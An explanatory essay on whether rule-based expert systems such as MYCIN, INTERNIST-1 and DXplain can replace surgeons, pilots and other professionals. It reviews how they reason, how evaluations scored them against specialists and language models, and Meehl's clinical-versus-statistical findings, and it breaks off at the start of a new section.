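# Whether rule-based expert systems can safely replace surgeons, pilots and other skilled professionals

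## What a rule-based expert system is, and what replacing a professional would mean

A rule-based expert system is a computer program that reaches conclusions in a specialist field by applying if-then rules written by people. Usually a specialist such as a physician, chemist or engineer supplies the knowledge, and a programmer turns it into rules. Researchers at Stanford University built the best-known early examples in the 1960s and 1970s, and by the mid-1980s companies and governments were spending heavily on expert systems. Some builders and philosophers held that these programs could take over the work of trained practitioners, while others held that the programs could only assist them.

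Expert systems were attractive because good specialists are few and expensive, whereas anyone can copy a set of rules. The Stanford work began with DENDRAL, which the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum started in the mid-1960s. The program worked out the structure of an unknown organic compound from the fragments left when an instrument bombards a sample with electrons. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter by members of the Stanford group, describes DENDRAL as the first artificial intelligence (AI) program to put specialised knowledge ahead of general problem-solving methods.

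Around 1972 some of the same people turned to medicine and began MYCIN, a program for choosing antibiotics. They had reason to think doctors needed help. In one hospital study that the chapter reports, experts reviewed the treatment of 340 patients on antimicrobial drugs and judged 13% of the decisions rational and 66% clearly irrational. The group wanted a program that could "substitute for infectious disease experts when they are unavailable or inaccessible".

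### One rule, from question to conclusion

MYCIN has a knowledge base of rules and facts, and an inference engine that decides which rules apply and chains them into a conclusion. It also keeps a file of data on the current case, most of which a doctor supplies through a typed dialogue. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* reports that the knowledge base grew to about 500 rules.

*Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* shows the parts at work in one session. The patient was a real 34-year-old man at Stanford with signs of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord, though nobody used the program to suggest his treatment. A stained smear of his spinal fluid showed no bacteria, and a culture was still pending. This problem is common because a laboratory often needs a day or two to identify an organism, and a very sick patient cannot wait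 that long for a drug.

After 34 questions, the program asked whether the man had caught the infection in hospital. The user typed WHY instead of answering, and the program printed the rule it was trying to apply, RULE545. In plainer words the rule runs as follows. If

- the infection that needs treatment is meningitis,
- the stain of the culture showed no organisms,
- the infection is bacterial,
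- the patient has not had neurosurgery,
- the patient is more than ten days old, and
- the patient caught the infection in hospital,

then there is evidence for *E. coli* (.75), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (.5), a type of staphylococcus (.3) and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

The engine had reached this rule by working backwards from its goal of choosing a treatment. Treatment depends on which organisms might be present, so the engine fetched the rules that draw conclusions about organisms and checked their conditions one at a time. If a condition was unsettled, resolving it became a new goal. Seven other rules had helped establish that the infection was bacterial. The age condition needed only the answer to question 2. When the rules cannot supply a missing fact, the program asks the user, which is why it asked question 35. If the user does not know either, the engine drops the rule and continues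 with the others.

The user typed "yes", so RULE545 applied and the engine added its conclusions to the case data. Four questions later the user confirmed that the man was a burn patient, so RULE578 also applied and added further evidence for *Pseudomonas*. The program then listed four organisms that treatment should cover, asked about allergies, kidney function and weight, and recommended ampicillin and gentamicin in doses calculated for a 70-kilogram man.

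The engine contains nothing about meningitis. The Stanford group later kept the engine, removed the medical rules, and offered the result, EMYCIN, as a shell that people in other fields could load with their own rules. Because the rules are separate from the engine, a specialist can also correct RULE545 without changing the code that runs it. The if-then format is very old. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* mentions Babylonian tablets, catalogued by about 650 BC, that pair symptoms with prognoses in this form.

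### How MYCIN weighs evidence

The .75 in RULE545 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 to +1. In *Details of the Consultation System*, Shortliffe explains that +1 means a statement is definitely true, −1 means it is definitely false, and 0 means there is no evidence or the evidence balances out. The specialist who contributes a rule also supplies its certainty factor.

Conditions can also be uncertain, and the engine then gives the whole premise the certainty of its weakest condition. Shortliffe gives the example of an organism that is gram-negative (1.0), probably rod-shaped (.8) and perhaps aerobic (.6), so the premise gets .6. If the rule itself has a certainty of .8, the conclusion gets .6 × .8, or .48. A condition at .2 or below counts as false. In the meningitis session, the last figure listed for "the infection is bacterial" was .98, and .75 × .98 is about .74, which matches the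 figure shown for *E. coli* after RULE545.

Often several rules point to the same conclusion. For two positive certainty factors the engine uses

CF = CF1 + CF2(1 − CF1)

Suppose one rule supports *E. coli* at 0.6 and another at 0.5. The first rule leaves a gap of 0.4 below certainty. The second closes half of that gap, so the result is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. Reversing the order gives the same result, 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. In the session, the figure for *E. coli* is .93 after a second rule, RULE557. The transcript does not label this figure as a running total, but if it is one, RULE557 contributed about .73.

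*Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, in which MYCIN's builders review the method, explains that some of these certainty factors came from published statistics on disease, but most combine likelihood with how serious an error would be. A factor of .93 therefore doesn't mean "93% likely". For example, several organisms besides *Pseudomonas* can infect a burned patient, but the author of RULE578, the burn rule, gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. A low number can also simply mean that the author was unsure of the rule.

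Under the formula above, ten weak rules at 0.2 each combine to about 0.89, even if all ten rest on much the same observation. The early version of the engine added up support and opposition separately, then subtracted opposition from support. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring a conclusion to 0.999, and a single opposing rule at 0.8 would then cut it to 0.199, just under the threshold below which the program ignores it. From about 1977 the engine divided the difference by one minus the smaller of the two strengths, which gives about 0.99 in this example. *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* later showed that the original definition of certainty factors was inconsistent with the functions that combined them.

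MYCIN's builders knew of most of these problems but accepted them because the program's recommendations compared well with those of specialists. They also conceded that the task was forgiving, since MYCIN only had to produce a group of likely causes, and one or two drugs can cover a whole group. They wrote that if it had needed to name the single best diagnosis, there would have been reason to doubt that the one with the highest certainty factor was correct. A surgeon deciding whether to open a patient's abdomen is closer to that harder case.

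### Autopilots, formulas and learned models

People often put other kinds of program under the same heading, and evidence about one kind then passes for evidence about another.

Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, cite an autopilot as a program that performs at a high level without any explicit representation of knowledge. Engineers put knowledge into it, but they built that knowledge into the code for a single use. The paper's other example is a payroll program, which ordinarily computes the tax due. If its tax knowledge sat in a separate knowledge base, a user could also ask how the tax would change with two more deductions, without anyone rewriting the program. Bobrow and colleagues admit that the boundary between the two kinds of program is imprecise, since programmers can make knowledge more or less explicit.

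So a long record of reliable autopilots does not show that a pilot's judgement can be written into a knowledge base. That record is evidence about expert systems only where the two kinds of program share the relevant feature. One important feature they share is that somebody had to decide beforehand what the program would do.

Statistical formulas are harder to tell apart from rules. A formula might add up weighted symptoms and report the chance of a disease, and Shortliffe points out that any conditional probability can be written in if-then form. The difference lies mostly in where the numbers come from and in whether a practitioner can follow the steps. A doctor can read RULE545, for example, and disagree with its fourth condition. Buchanan (1981), in *Research on Expert Systems*, lists usefulness, high performance and transparency as the marks of an expert system, and uses transparency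 to distinguish it from statistical programs. He says these programs perform well on many important problems, but that going back over their algebra tells a doctor very little.

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules its makers wrote down. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, most of what is now called AI models the statistical properties of large sets of training data, while the approaches that dominated from the 1960s to the 1980s were not based on statistics. The strongest AI systems of 2026 are learned models, so findings about rule-based expert systems, whether favourable or unfavourable, do not carry over to them without further argument. Where rules fail because specialists cannot put their skill into words, a model trained on examples may avoid the problem, but it also lacks the readable rules that might lead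 a doctor to trust an expert system.

### A task, a job, and three degrees of replacement

According to Bobrow and colleagues, the typical working expert system focuses narrowly on one task. They suggest choosing a task that takes an expert an hour or two. A shorter task probably has a simpler solution, and a much longer one tends to need an unbounded amount of knowledge. A profession consists of such tasks and whatever connects them.

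XCON, an expert system at the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), shows the difference in a modest setting. It checked customers' computer orders and worked out how the parts should fit together. By 1986 it was configuring over 97% of the orders for one line of machines, but DEC still employed the technical editors who dealt with those orders. Bobrow and colleagues report that the editors got more done and spent their time on the interesting problems.

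MYCIN's task was narrower than it may look. The program asked whether a physician had observed a stiff neck or other neurological signs, and whether the patient's history was consistent with epiglottitis, a swelling at the top of the windpipe. Only someone with medical training can answer the second question. Somebody also had to examine the patient, suspect meningitis and take the spinal fluid before using the program. When its builders spoke of a substitute for an expert, they meant a substitute for the specialist whom the treating doctor would otherwise have telephoned, not for the treating doctor.

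For a surgeon the gap between task and job is wider still, because surgery requires manual skill as well as judgement. A knowledge base might hold excellent rules on when to operate, but the program would still produce only text. Replacing the surgeon would also require a machine that can see, cut and stitch, and a separate argument that it does so well. Much of a pilot's job is monitoring flights on which nothing goes wrong, and a small part is handling rare emergencies. A program could take over nearly all of a pilot's hours and still be unable to handle those emergencies, which are when an airline most needs a pilot.

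Programs also differ in how much authority they have. An adviser recommends an action, and a person decides and acts. A supervised actor takes the action itself, while a person can stop it. A sole actor takes the action with no qualified person watching.

| Degree | In surgery | In flying |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | The program recommends removing an appendix; a surgeon decides, and operates | The program suggests an airport for a diversion; the pilot chooses one and flies there |
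| Supervised actor | The program steers a cutting tool while a surgeon stands ready to halt it | The program holds height and heading while a pilot watches the instruments |
| Sole actor | The program decides and a machine operates, with no surgeon watching | The aircraft flies with no pilot on board and none watching from the ground |

The degree of replacement can differ from task to task within a profession. On one flight, a program may hold the altitude by itself and only advise on the route. The claim that "expert systems can replace pilots" is therefore vague until someone specifies which tasks and which degree, and we can infer little about the other two degrees even from a good deal of evidence for the adviser's role. MYCIN's builders designed it as an adviser. A doctor who disliked its choice of ampicillin could reject the drug and ask for the next best option, as the user in the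 meningitis session did. Bobrow and colleagues likewise describe Pride, a system for designing the paper path in copying machines, as a designer's assistant "rather than an 'automated designer'", because they expected it would always lack some design knowledge.

### The boom, and a panel in 1985

In the 1980s, optimism about expert systems was more common than such caution. Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* describes a wave of start-ups selling tools and services for expert systems, with one veteran recalling about one new start-up a week. DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Feigenbaum maintained that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a capable professional's decisions, and he warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing unless the government funded a national effort. Public funding followed in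 the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe, but the market collapsed at the end of the decade.

In 1985, during the expert-systems boom, Allen Newell, the first president of the American AI association, wrote that expert systems were the field's major advance of the past ten years. The catalogue entry for the Computer History Museum's *AAAI-17 Invited Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) history* (2017) quotes him. That year's International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, in Los Angeles, included a panel called "Expert Systems: How Far Can They Go?" Terry Winograd of Stanford chaired it. The other panellists were Randall Davis, who had worked on MYCIN and was by then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stuart Dreyfus of Berkeley, and Brian Cantwell Smith of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. The proceedings entry, Winograd, Davis and colleagues (1985), *Expert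 Systems*, confirms the 1985 date. The abstract of *Expert Systems* (1989), the edited transcript in *AI Magazine*, mistakenly places the session at the 1989 conference.

How far an expert system can replace a professional can mean the share of the profession's tasks that rules can handle, or how far anyone should let the program act on its own conclusions. Progress on one need not bring progress on the other. MYCIN, for example, chose an antibiotic and calculated the dose in milligrams, but left the prescription to the doctor.

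## Expert-level performance on test cases

Evaluators usually say a program performs at expert level if it does at least as well as recognised specialists on the same cases, given the same information. This definition doesn't specify who picks the cases or who judges the answers, and either choice can change the score substantially.

A medical program's advice can be judged against what a culture, biopsy or autopsy eventually shows, or against what a good specialist would have said at the time. *The Problem of Evaluation* explains why MYCIN's builders chose the specialist. If the program recommended drugs against four likely bacteria and the laboratory later grew a fifth that no expert on the case had expected, they did not think it made sense to call that a mistake. They also could not go by whether patients recovered, since some die under the best available treatment and others get better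 on the wrong antibiotic. They therefore counted MYCIN as correct when it agreed with the experts, even if both turned out to be wrong. That seems reasonable for a program meant to replace a telephone call to a specialist, but a program that improved on the specialists could be marked down for disagreeing with them.

### Ten cases of meningitis

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes the best-known test of MYCIN. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods searched the records of a county hospital affiliated with Stanford and picked ten patients with infectious meningitis who had been hard to diagnose. At most three could have viral meningitis, and the ten had to include at least one viral, one tuberculous and one fungal case, as well as bacterial cases with and without organisms visible on the stain. The task was to choose drugs before the laboratory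 had identified the organism. The team wrote a detailed summary of each case up to the point of treatment and ran MYCIN on the summaries alone, without changing the program.

Eight people at Stanford worked from the same summaries: five faculty specialists in infectious diseases, a senior fellow in the same field, a senior resident and a senior medical student. They could take as long as they liked and use any textbook. The treatment the patients had actually received made a ninth set of prescriptions, and MYCIN's made a tenth.

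Eight specialists from other institutions, who had all published on managing meningitis, then judged the results. For each case, they were to write their own recommendation and rate the ten prescriptions as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The prescriptions were in random order and a standard format, and the evaluators did not know that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

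| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases in which at least five of eight evaluators accepted the prescription | Cases with a treatable organism left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
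| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it led the best faculty specialist by only two ratings out of 80. The study's significance test showed that the ten prescribers did not all perform equally well, but it did not show that MYCIN beat the faculty. The data support Yu and colleagues' conclusion that the program compared favourably with Stanford's specialists.

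The ranking depends on the measure. By majority vote, the doctors at the county hospital tied with MYCIN at seven cases out of ten. They did so partly by prescribing more drugs. In eight cases they gave two or three, though one or none would have been enough in six of those eight. Extra antibiotics can have toxic effects and make room for new infections, though a doctor can stop them once the laboratory results arrive. Faculty specialist 5, whom the evaluators rated below the resident, matched MYCIN in never leaving a treatable organism uncovered.

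Five of the seven uncovered organisms came from a single case of tuberculous meningitis. Yu and colleagues mention that a week of headache and other neurological symptoms before admission was a subtle clue to that disease. A doctor has to think of tuberculosis to recognize the clue, whereas the program checks the risk factors for each kind of meningitis every time.

In the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, it had prescribed penicillin. One of these patients had meningococcal meningitis, and four of the eight evaluators had also prescribed penicillin for that patient. The other four wanted to add a second drug, chloramphenicol, until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they marked MYCIN's choice as unacceptable. Penicillin would have been effective in all three cases, but the evaluators who objected were worried that the patient might have had a different infection.

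### Why MYCIN also scores 75%

MYCIN's builders had already run two evaluations on bacteremia, an infection of the bloodstream, and the program received about 75% approval in each. In the first, which Shortliffe reported in his 1974 dissertation, five faculty members and fellows at Stanford reviewed 15 cases, mostly from printouts. In the second, five evaluators from Stanford and five from elsewhere worked from the charts of 15 patients.

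The developers found 75% disappointing because they had wanted a majority of experts to approve the program's advice in at least 90% of cases before anyone used it on patients. But the evaluators in both studies knew they were judging a computer, and this seems to have affected some of them. One objected that the computer had no adequate sense of how sick the patient was. Neither study scored human prescribers on the same cases, so nobody knew how a specialist would have scored.

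The meningitis study provided the missing comparison with specialists. By majority vote, MYCIN scored 70%, close to its earlier 75%, while the five faculty specialists averaged only 44%. Hiding the program's identity therefore did not raise MYCIN's score, although the disease and the cases had also changed. The study did change the builders' view of the 90% target, since the specialists themselves scored far below it.

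Readers may also see a figure of 90.9% for MYCIN, but the builders' review of their three studies contains no such overall result. Ten out of eleven is 90.9%, so the figure may come from a small group of cases. Either way, it should not be compared with the 65%, which is a share of 80 separate ratings.

The human scores were low because the evaluators disagreed with one another. Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the MYCIN group, reanalysed the ratings and found that two evaluators agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59% of the time, on average. Overall, they accepted 428 of the 800 prescriptions they rated, or 53.5%. Two people accepting prescriptions at random at that rate would agree about half the time (0.535² + 0.465² ≈ 0.50), so the experts agreed only about nine percentage points more often than chance. Letsinger also found 15 instances in which an evaluator rejected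 a prescription identical to his own, and 22 in which one rated identical treatments for the same patient differently. Some of these evaluators were probably reacting to the doses, which they had been told to ignore.

Disagreement this large among raters pushes everyone's score towards the middle and hides real differences. MYCIN may have looked comparable to the specialists partly because the ratings were too noisy to show a difference between them, though the ratings were good enough to separate a student from a specialist.

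Letsinger then scored the evaluators against each other by matching their own recommendations to prescriptions on the list. They averaged about 70%, and half of them beat the highest-scoring of the ten prescribers. They may have had an advantage, since they could read the ten prescriptions before settling on their own. Still, the claim that MYCIN outperformed every human in the study is true only of the nine human prescribers.

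The same issues of counting come up in much newer work, where the same data can be used to promote or criticize a system. Researchers in Peru tested OneChoice, an AI-based adviser on antibiotics for bloodstream infections, on 366 cases with 94 physicians. A 2026 review, *AI-based clinical decision support systems for antibiotic therapy in common adult infections*, reports that the physicians' decisions matched the system's in 96.1% of cases if any of its recommended treatments counted, and in 74.6% if only its first choice did. Agreement also depended on which physicians were compared with the system. The Peruvian team's own paper, *Comparison of OneChoice AI-based clinical decision support recommendations with infectious disease specialists*, puts it at 0.78 for specialists and 0.61 for other physicians, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

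### INTERNIST-1 and the whole of internal medicine

MYCIN's tests covered narrow groups of infections. At the University of Pittsburgh, the physician Jack Myers and the computer scientist Harry Pople tried to cover all of general internal medicine with one program, INTERNIST-1. Myers and his students compiled its knowledge base, profiles of more than 500 diseases, largely from the medical literature. As with MYCIN, people had written the knowledge down explicitly and in advance, though not as if-then rules.

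A profile lists the findings that can occur in a disease, and the program scores every disease that might explain something about the patient. Each finding the disease explains adds between 1 and 80 points, depending on how strongly it suggests that disease. An expected finding that the patient lacks subtracts up to 30 points, and a finding the disease cannot explain subtracts up to 40. When the leading disease is 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor, or has no competitor, the program diagnoses it. The program then sets aside every finding that this disease could explain and repeats the process on the rest, so it can diagnose several diseases in one patient.

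In *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) tested the program on difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. In each case a physician, the discussant, reasons from the written record to a diagnosis, and a pathologist then gives the answer. Diagnoses could therefore be checked against a known answer, which was not possible in the MYCIN studies. The 19 cases contained 43 major diagnoses. Miller and colleagues counted a diagnosis as correct if the program or doctor stated it firmly or put it at the top of an unresolved list.

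| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Case discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses, out of 43 | 25 | 28 | 35 |
| Diagnoses missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses made | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| Wrong diagnoses stated firmly | 5 | 8 | 11 |

The program did nearly as well as the clinicians but much worse than the discussants, who are the fairer comparison because they had the same published findings. However, it gave a firm but wrong diagnosis less than half as often as the discussants did, which could matter a good deal to a patient whose surgeon might act on a firm diagnosis.

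Miller and colleagues started with 42 cases and kept 19. They dropped every case with a major diagnosis missing from the knowledge base, reasoning that the program could not name a disease it did not contain. They estimated that the knowledge base covered 70 to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If a typical case involves three such diagnoses, the chance that all three are present is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%, so it is not surprising that more than half the cases were lost. Dropping them is fair for testing the program's reasoning, but much less fair for predicting how it would do in a hospital, where nobody can sort the patients by final diagnosis beforehand.

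INTERNIST-1's errors were more informative than its score. The program had no way to record the order in which findings appeared. *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010) illustrates the problem with two patients. One, with appendicitis, has pain around the navel, then a few hours later pain in the lower right abdomen, then fever. The other, with Crohn's disease (a chronic inflammation of the bowel), has had fever and pain in the lower right abdomen for a long time and later develops pain around the navel. The program would receive the same findings for both, except for the word "acute" in the first case and "chronic" in the second. The first patient probably needs an operation soon, and a surgeon would learn that mainly from the order of events.

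Two of the diagnoses the program missed in the 1982 test involved severity. It could not properly account for how far one patient's potassium had fallen, or for how badly inflamed blood vessels had affected an organ in the other case. The program also had trouble with anatomy. In one case, it could not tell whether the pancreas or the liver was pressing on the patient's stomach, and it diagnosed liver cancer when the patient had an inflamed pancreas.

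INTERNIST-1's most common error, made six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. One patient had low potassium and hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver disease. Once the program had diagnosed the encephalopathy, it treated the low potassium as explained, because the disease profile listed it. But low potassium helps cause the condition, so the program should have looked for a separate cause of the low potassium. The program also could not withdraw a diagnosis that later evidence contradicted. Miller and colleagues judged it not reliable enough for clinical use.

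### Four programs, and a comparison with language models

By the 1990s several diagnostic programs were on sale, including Quick Medical Reference (QMR), the successor to INTERNIST-1. Eta Berner and colleagues compared QMR with DXplain, Iliad and Meditel in *Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems* (1994). Ten expert clinicians wrote up 105 difficult cases from real patients. The proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 0.52 to 0.71, and no program was best on every measure. On average the programs suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses that the experts considered reasonable, and the mean proportion of relevant diagnoses ranged from 0.19 to 0.37. However, each program also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not considered but agreed were relevant.

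Those results are decent for a program that advises a physician but poor for one that acts alone. A physician can skim a list of mostly irrelevant suggestions and pick out the two worth pursuing, and Berner and colleagues recommended the programs only for physicians able to do that. *Relationships Among Performance Scores of Four Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Berner, Jackson and Algina, 1996), a follow-up on the same 105 cases, used seven scores for each program. One recorded only whether the knowledge base contained the disease, and another whether the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere on the program's list.

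DXplain is still in use, with more than 2,680 disease profiles. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) compared it with GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, two large language models, which are trained to produce text. The 36 cases came from real patients and had apparently never been published, so they were unlikely to be in the language models' training data. Each system had to list 25 diagnoses in order of likelihood. With laboratory results included, DXplain listed the correct diagnosis in 26 cases (72%), GPT-4 in 23 (64%) and Gemini in 21 (58%). Without laboratory results, the figures were 20 (56%), 15 (42%) and 14 (39%).

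None of these differences reached statistical significance. Listing the diagnosis anywhere among 25 suggestions is also a much looser standard than the one used for INTERNIST-1 in 1982. If only the first five suggestions count, the scores with laboratory results fall to 14 cases for DXplain, 13 for GPT-4 and 8 for Gemini. Feldman and colleagues work at the laboratory that develops DXplain, but they took precautions, such as recruiting physicians from outside the DXplain team to read the cases.

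DXplain completely missed nine of the 36 diagnoses, even though all of them were in its knowledge base. Some of these patients had a rare disease and only vague findings such as fever and anaemia, for which the program favours common diseases. Another patient, with a tear in the wall of the aorta, had been in pain for three weeks, and DXplain's stored weights counted too heavily against the diagnosis when symptoms had lasted that long. At least one of the two language models found the answer in six of the nine cases, and DXplain found seven of the twelve that GPT-4 missed. Using both kinds of program would probably work better than using either alone.

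Feldman and colleagues ran the language models in March 2024, and both models are now well out of date. In *Computerized diagnostic decision support systems*, Bridges, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared the similarly old ChatGPT-4 with Isabel Pro, a diagnostic program that searches a curated set of medical references. Isabel Pro listed the correct diagnosis among its first ten suggestions in 65% of 201 cases, and ChatGPT-4 did so in 69%. However, when the researchers repeated one set of prompts word for word, ChatGPT-4 gave the correct diagnosis the same rank in only 79 of the 201 cases.

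Tests of newer models have tended to leave out expert systems. Mass General Brigham's *AI chatbot lacks clinical reasoning* describes an April 2026 study of 21 language models. According to *LLMs fall short on clinical reasoning tasks*, the models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0, and were tested on 29 standard cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Given all the relevant information, every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but all of them did poorly at the earlier stages, such as listing possible diagnoses to test.

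The 90% is far above DXplain's 72%, but the two sets of cases are not comparable because Feldman and colleagues chose theirs to be difficult. The 2026 study ran from January to December 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, so it missed the strongest models of late 2026. DXplain probably would not match those models, but nobody seems to have published a direct comparison.

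### From a written case to a patient

All these tests begin after someone has turned a patient into a written case, which is skilled work. Miller recalls that an INTERNIST-1 analysis typically took a clinician 60 to 90 minutes, much of it spent translating the patient's findings into the program's vocabulary. DXplain needed similar preparation in 2025, whereas the language models could read the case as written. Feldman and colleagues asked three physicians to mark the findings in each case that mattered for the diagnosis. In a sample of the cases, all three agreed on only about 20% of the findings that any of them had marked, and about half were marked by only one physician. Much of the judgement credited to the program may therefore lie in choosing which findings to enter.

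MYCIN's first evaluators complained that they could not get an adequate feel for the patients from a printout of questions and answers, and wondered how the program could. The complaint still seems to have some force, since the 2026 language models did well with complete information but badly before they had it.

A written case also tests only the final diagnosis. Miller describes diagnosis as a process in which the doctor orders a test, waits, looks again and sometimes tries a treatment to see whether it works. A program that reaches the right diagnosis from a complete case record may still order the wrong test on the first day. The 36 cases that Feldman and colleagues used come from an earlier experiment that was somewhat closer to practice. In that experiment, Friedman (1999) had 216 physicians and medical students work on nine of the cases each, first alone and then with Iliad or QMR.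 Their diagnoses improved with the program, and the students' improved most. This is evidence for using such programs as advisers, since a person chose what to enter and what to believe, but the experiment took place in a laboratory and no patient received treatment as a result.

Test cases may also differ from the patients a program would be used for in practice. All ten patients in the 1979 study had infectious meningitis, so the study could not show what MYCIN would have recommended for someone whose stiff neck and fever had another cause. Yu and colleagues defended using varied, difficult cases on the grounds that consecutive admissions might have included too few kinds of meningitis to test the program fully. They were probably right, but the choice makes it hard to estimate how often MYCIN would err in ordinary practice.

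Ten cases is also a very small sample. A program that failed to cover a treatable organism in one case out of four would still have no failures in ten cases about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). MYCIN's perfect record on that measure therefore doesn't rule out a failure rate that no hospital would accept. The team had tried the program on several hundred other cases and found it competent, but the 1979 paper gives no comparable scores for them. Newer systems have the same difficulty outside the test set. *Evaluation of large language models in a pulmonology outpatient clinic* found that ChatGPT-5.2 and two other language models reached only moderate agreement with the physicians' reference diagnosis on real outpatients at a lung clinic in 2026.

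Most of these scores also treat all errors alike. In the 1979 ratings, "not acceptable" covered both a penicillin prescription that would have worked and the failure to give a patient with tuberculous meningitis any effective drug. Someone deciding whether to let a program act alone needs to know how many of its errors would injure a patient, and how badly.

Some recent studies do grade harm. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought prompting in a GPT chatbot for BCID2 interpretation and stewardship*, evaluators compared a chatbot with a hospital's own antibiotic team on 43 cases of bacteremia, MYCIN's original subject. They rated the advice harmful or inadequate in 13% of assessments for the chatbot and 4% for the hospital team. The chatbot is a learned model, so the 13% doesn't measure how rule-based systems perform, but the study shows why grading harm matters. An evaluator who checked only the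 name of the organism would have ranked the chatbot above the hospital team. The chatbot made no inadequate identifications, while the hospital team once recorded the wrong species of *Klebsiella* because of a slip in a note template, though the treatment it recommended was still appropriate. According to a 2026 review, *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, most of the chatbot's errors involved failing to recommend an ultrasound scan of the heart when the infection might have spread to the heart or blood vessels.

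## The argument for giving the decision to the better performer

If a program diagnosed patients better than doctors do, hospitals would need a reason to go on using it only as an adviser. James Mazoué pressed this point in *Diagnosis Without Doctors*, a 1990 paper in the *Journal of Medicine and Philosophy*. He was arguing against the "standard view", which holds that diagnostic programs can help doctors but cannot replace them. His argument has four premises:

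1. Doctors are prone to many kinds of diagnostic error.
2. Collecting information about a patient and drawing a diagnosis from it are separate tasks.
3. Programs may come to draw diagnoses more accurately, more reliably and more cheaply than doctors.
4. If they do, keeping doctors in that role would be unethical.

Mazoué called this arrangement "human-assisted computer diagnosis". People would still examine and treat the patient, but the program would decide what was wrong. The argument doesn't depend on how the program works, so it would support using a learned model instead of an expert system wherever the learned model did better.

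### Clinicians and formulas

The best evidence that a mechanical method could make fewer errors than people comes from research that began long before expert systems existed. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of about 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons. He listed 21 facts about each man, such as the type of crime and the number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Prison psychiatrists also made predictions. When two of them predicted success on parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 76% for the count. When they predicted failure, they were right only 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 69% for the count. They also made no prediction in doubtful cases, while the count covered every man.

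The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed this study and others like it in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of combining information. In clinical prediction, a person thinks over the facts and reaches a conclusion. In statistical prediction, a formula or table turns the facts into a prediction, and anyone who applies it correctly gets the same answer. The facts can be of any kind, including a psychiatrist's impressions.

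In one of the studies, a clerk predicted the grades of 162 first-year students at the University of Minnesota by putting two numbers, school rank and an aptitude score, into an equation. Counsellors predicted the same grades using those two numbers, several more tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. For men, the correlation with actual grades was 0.45 for the clerk's predictions and 0.35 for the counsellors'. For women, it was 0.70 for the clerk's and 0.69 for the counsellors'.

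Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces Meehl's tally of 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly one counts. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. Nearly all the studies were about predicting success in training, reoffending or recovery from psychosis, and Meehl thought it was too early to state a general law. He also pointed out that readers knew little about how skilled the clinicians were.

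The pattern still held four decades later. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) summarises a meta-analysis of 136 studies containing 617 comparisons. It counts a study as a win for one side if the gap was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly ties and 8 favoured the clinicians. The full paper, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), reports that mechanical methods had an average advantage of about 10% and did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. The 64 wins are 47% of the studies, the top of that range.

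The clinicians had more information than the formula in most of these studies, and never less. Their experience made little difference. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find some field in which clinicians reliably won, but the eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common. This strongly supports the claim that people combine evidence badly, but gives less support for replacing them, because nearly half the studies were ties. Grove and Meehl would count a tie in the formula's favor because it usually costs less. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as a supervised clerk applying a formula. But they also mention a commercial service that charged $30 to interpret a personality test, which a clinician earning $30 an hour could do in 10 to 40 minutes, for $5 to $20.

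### Would expert rules do as well?

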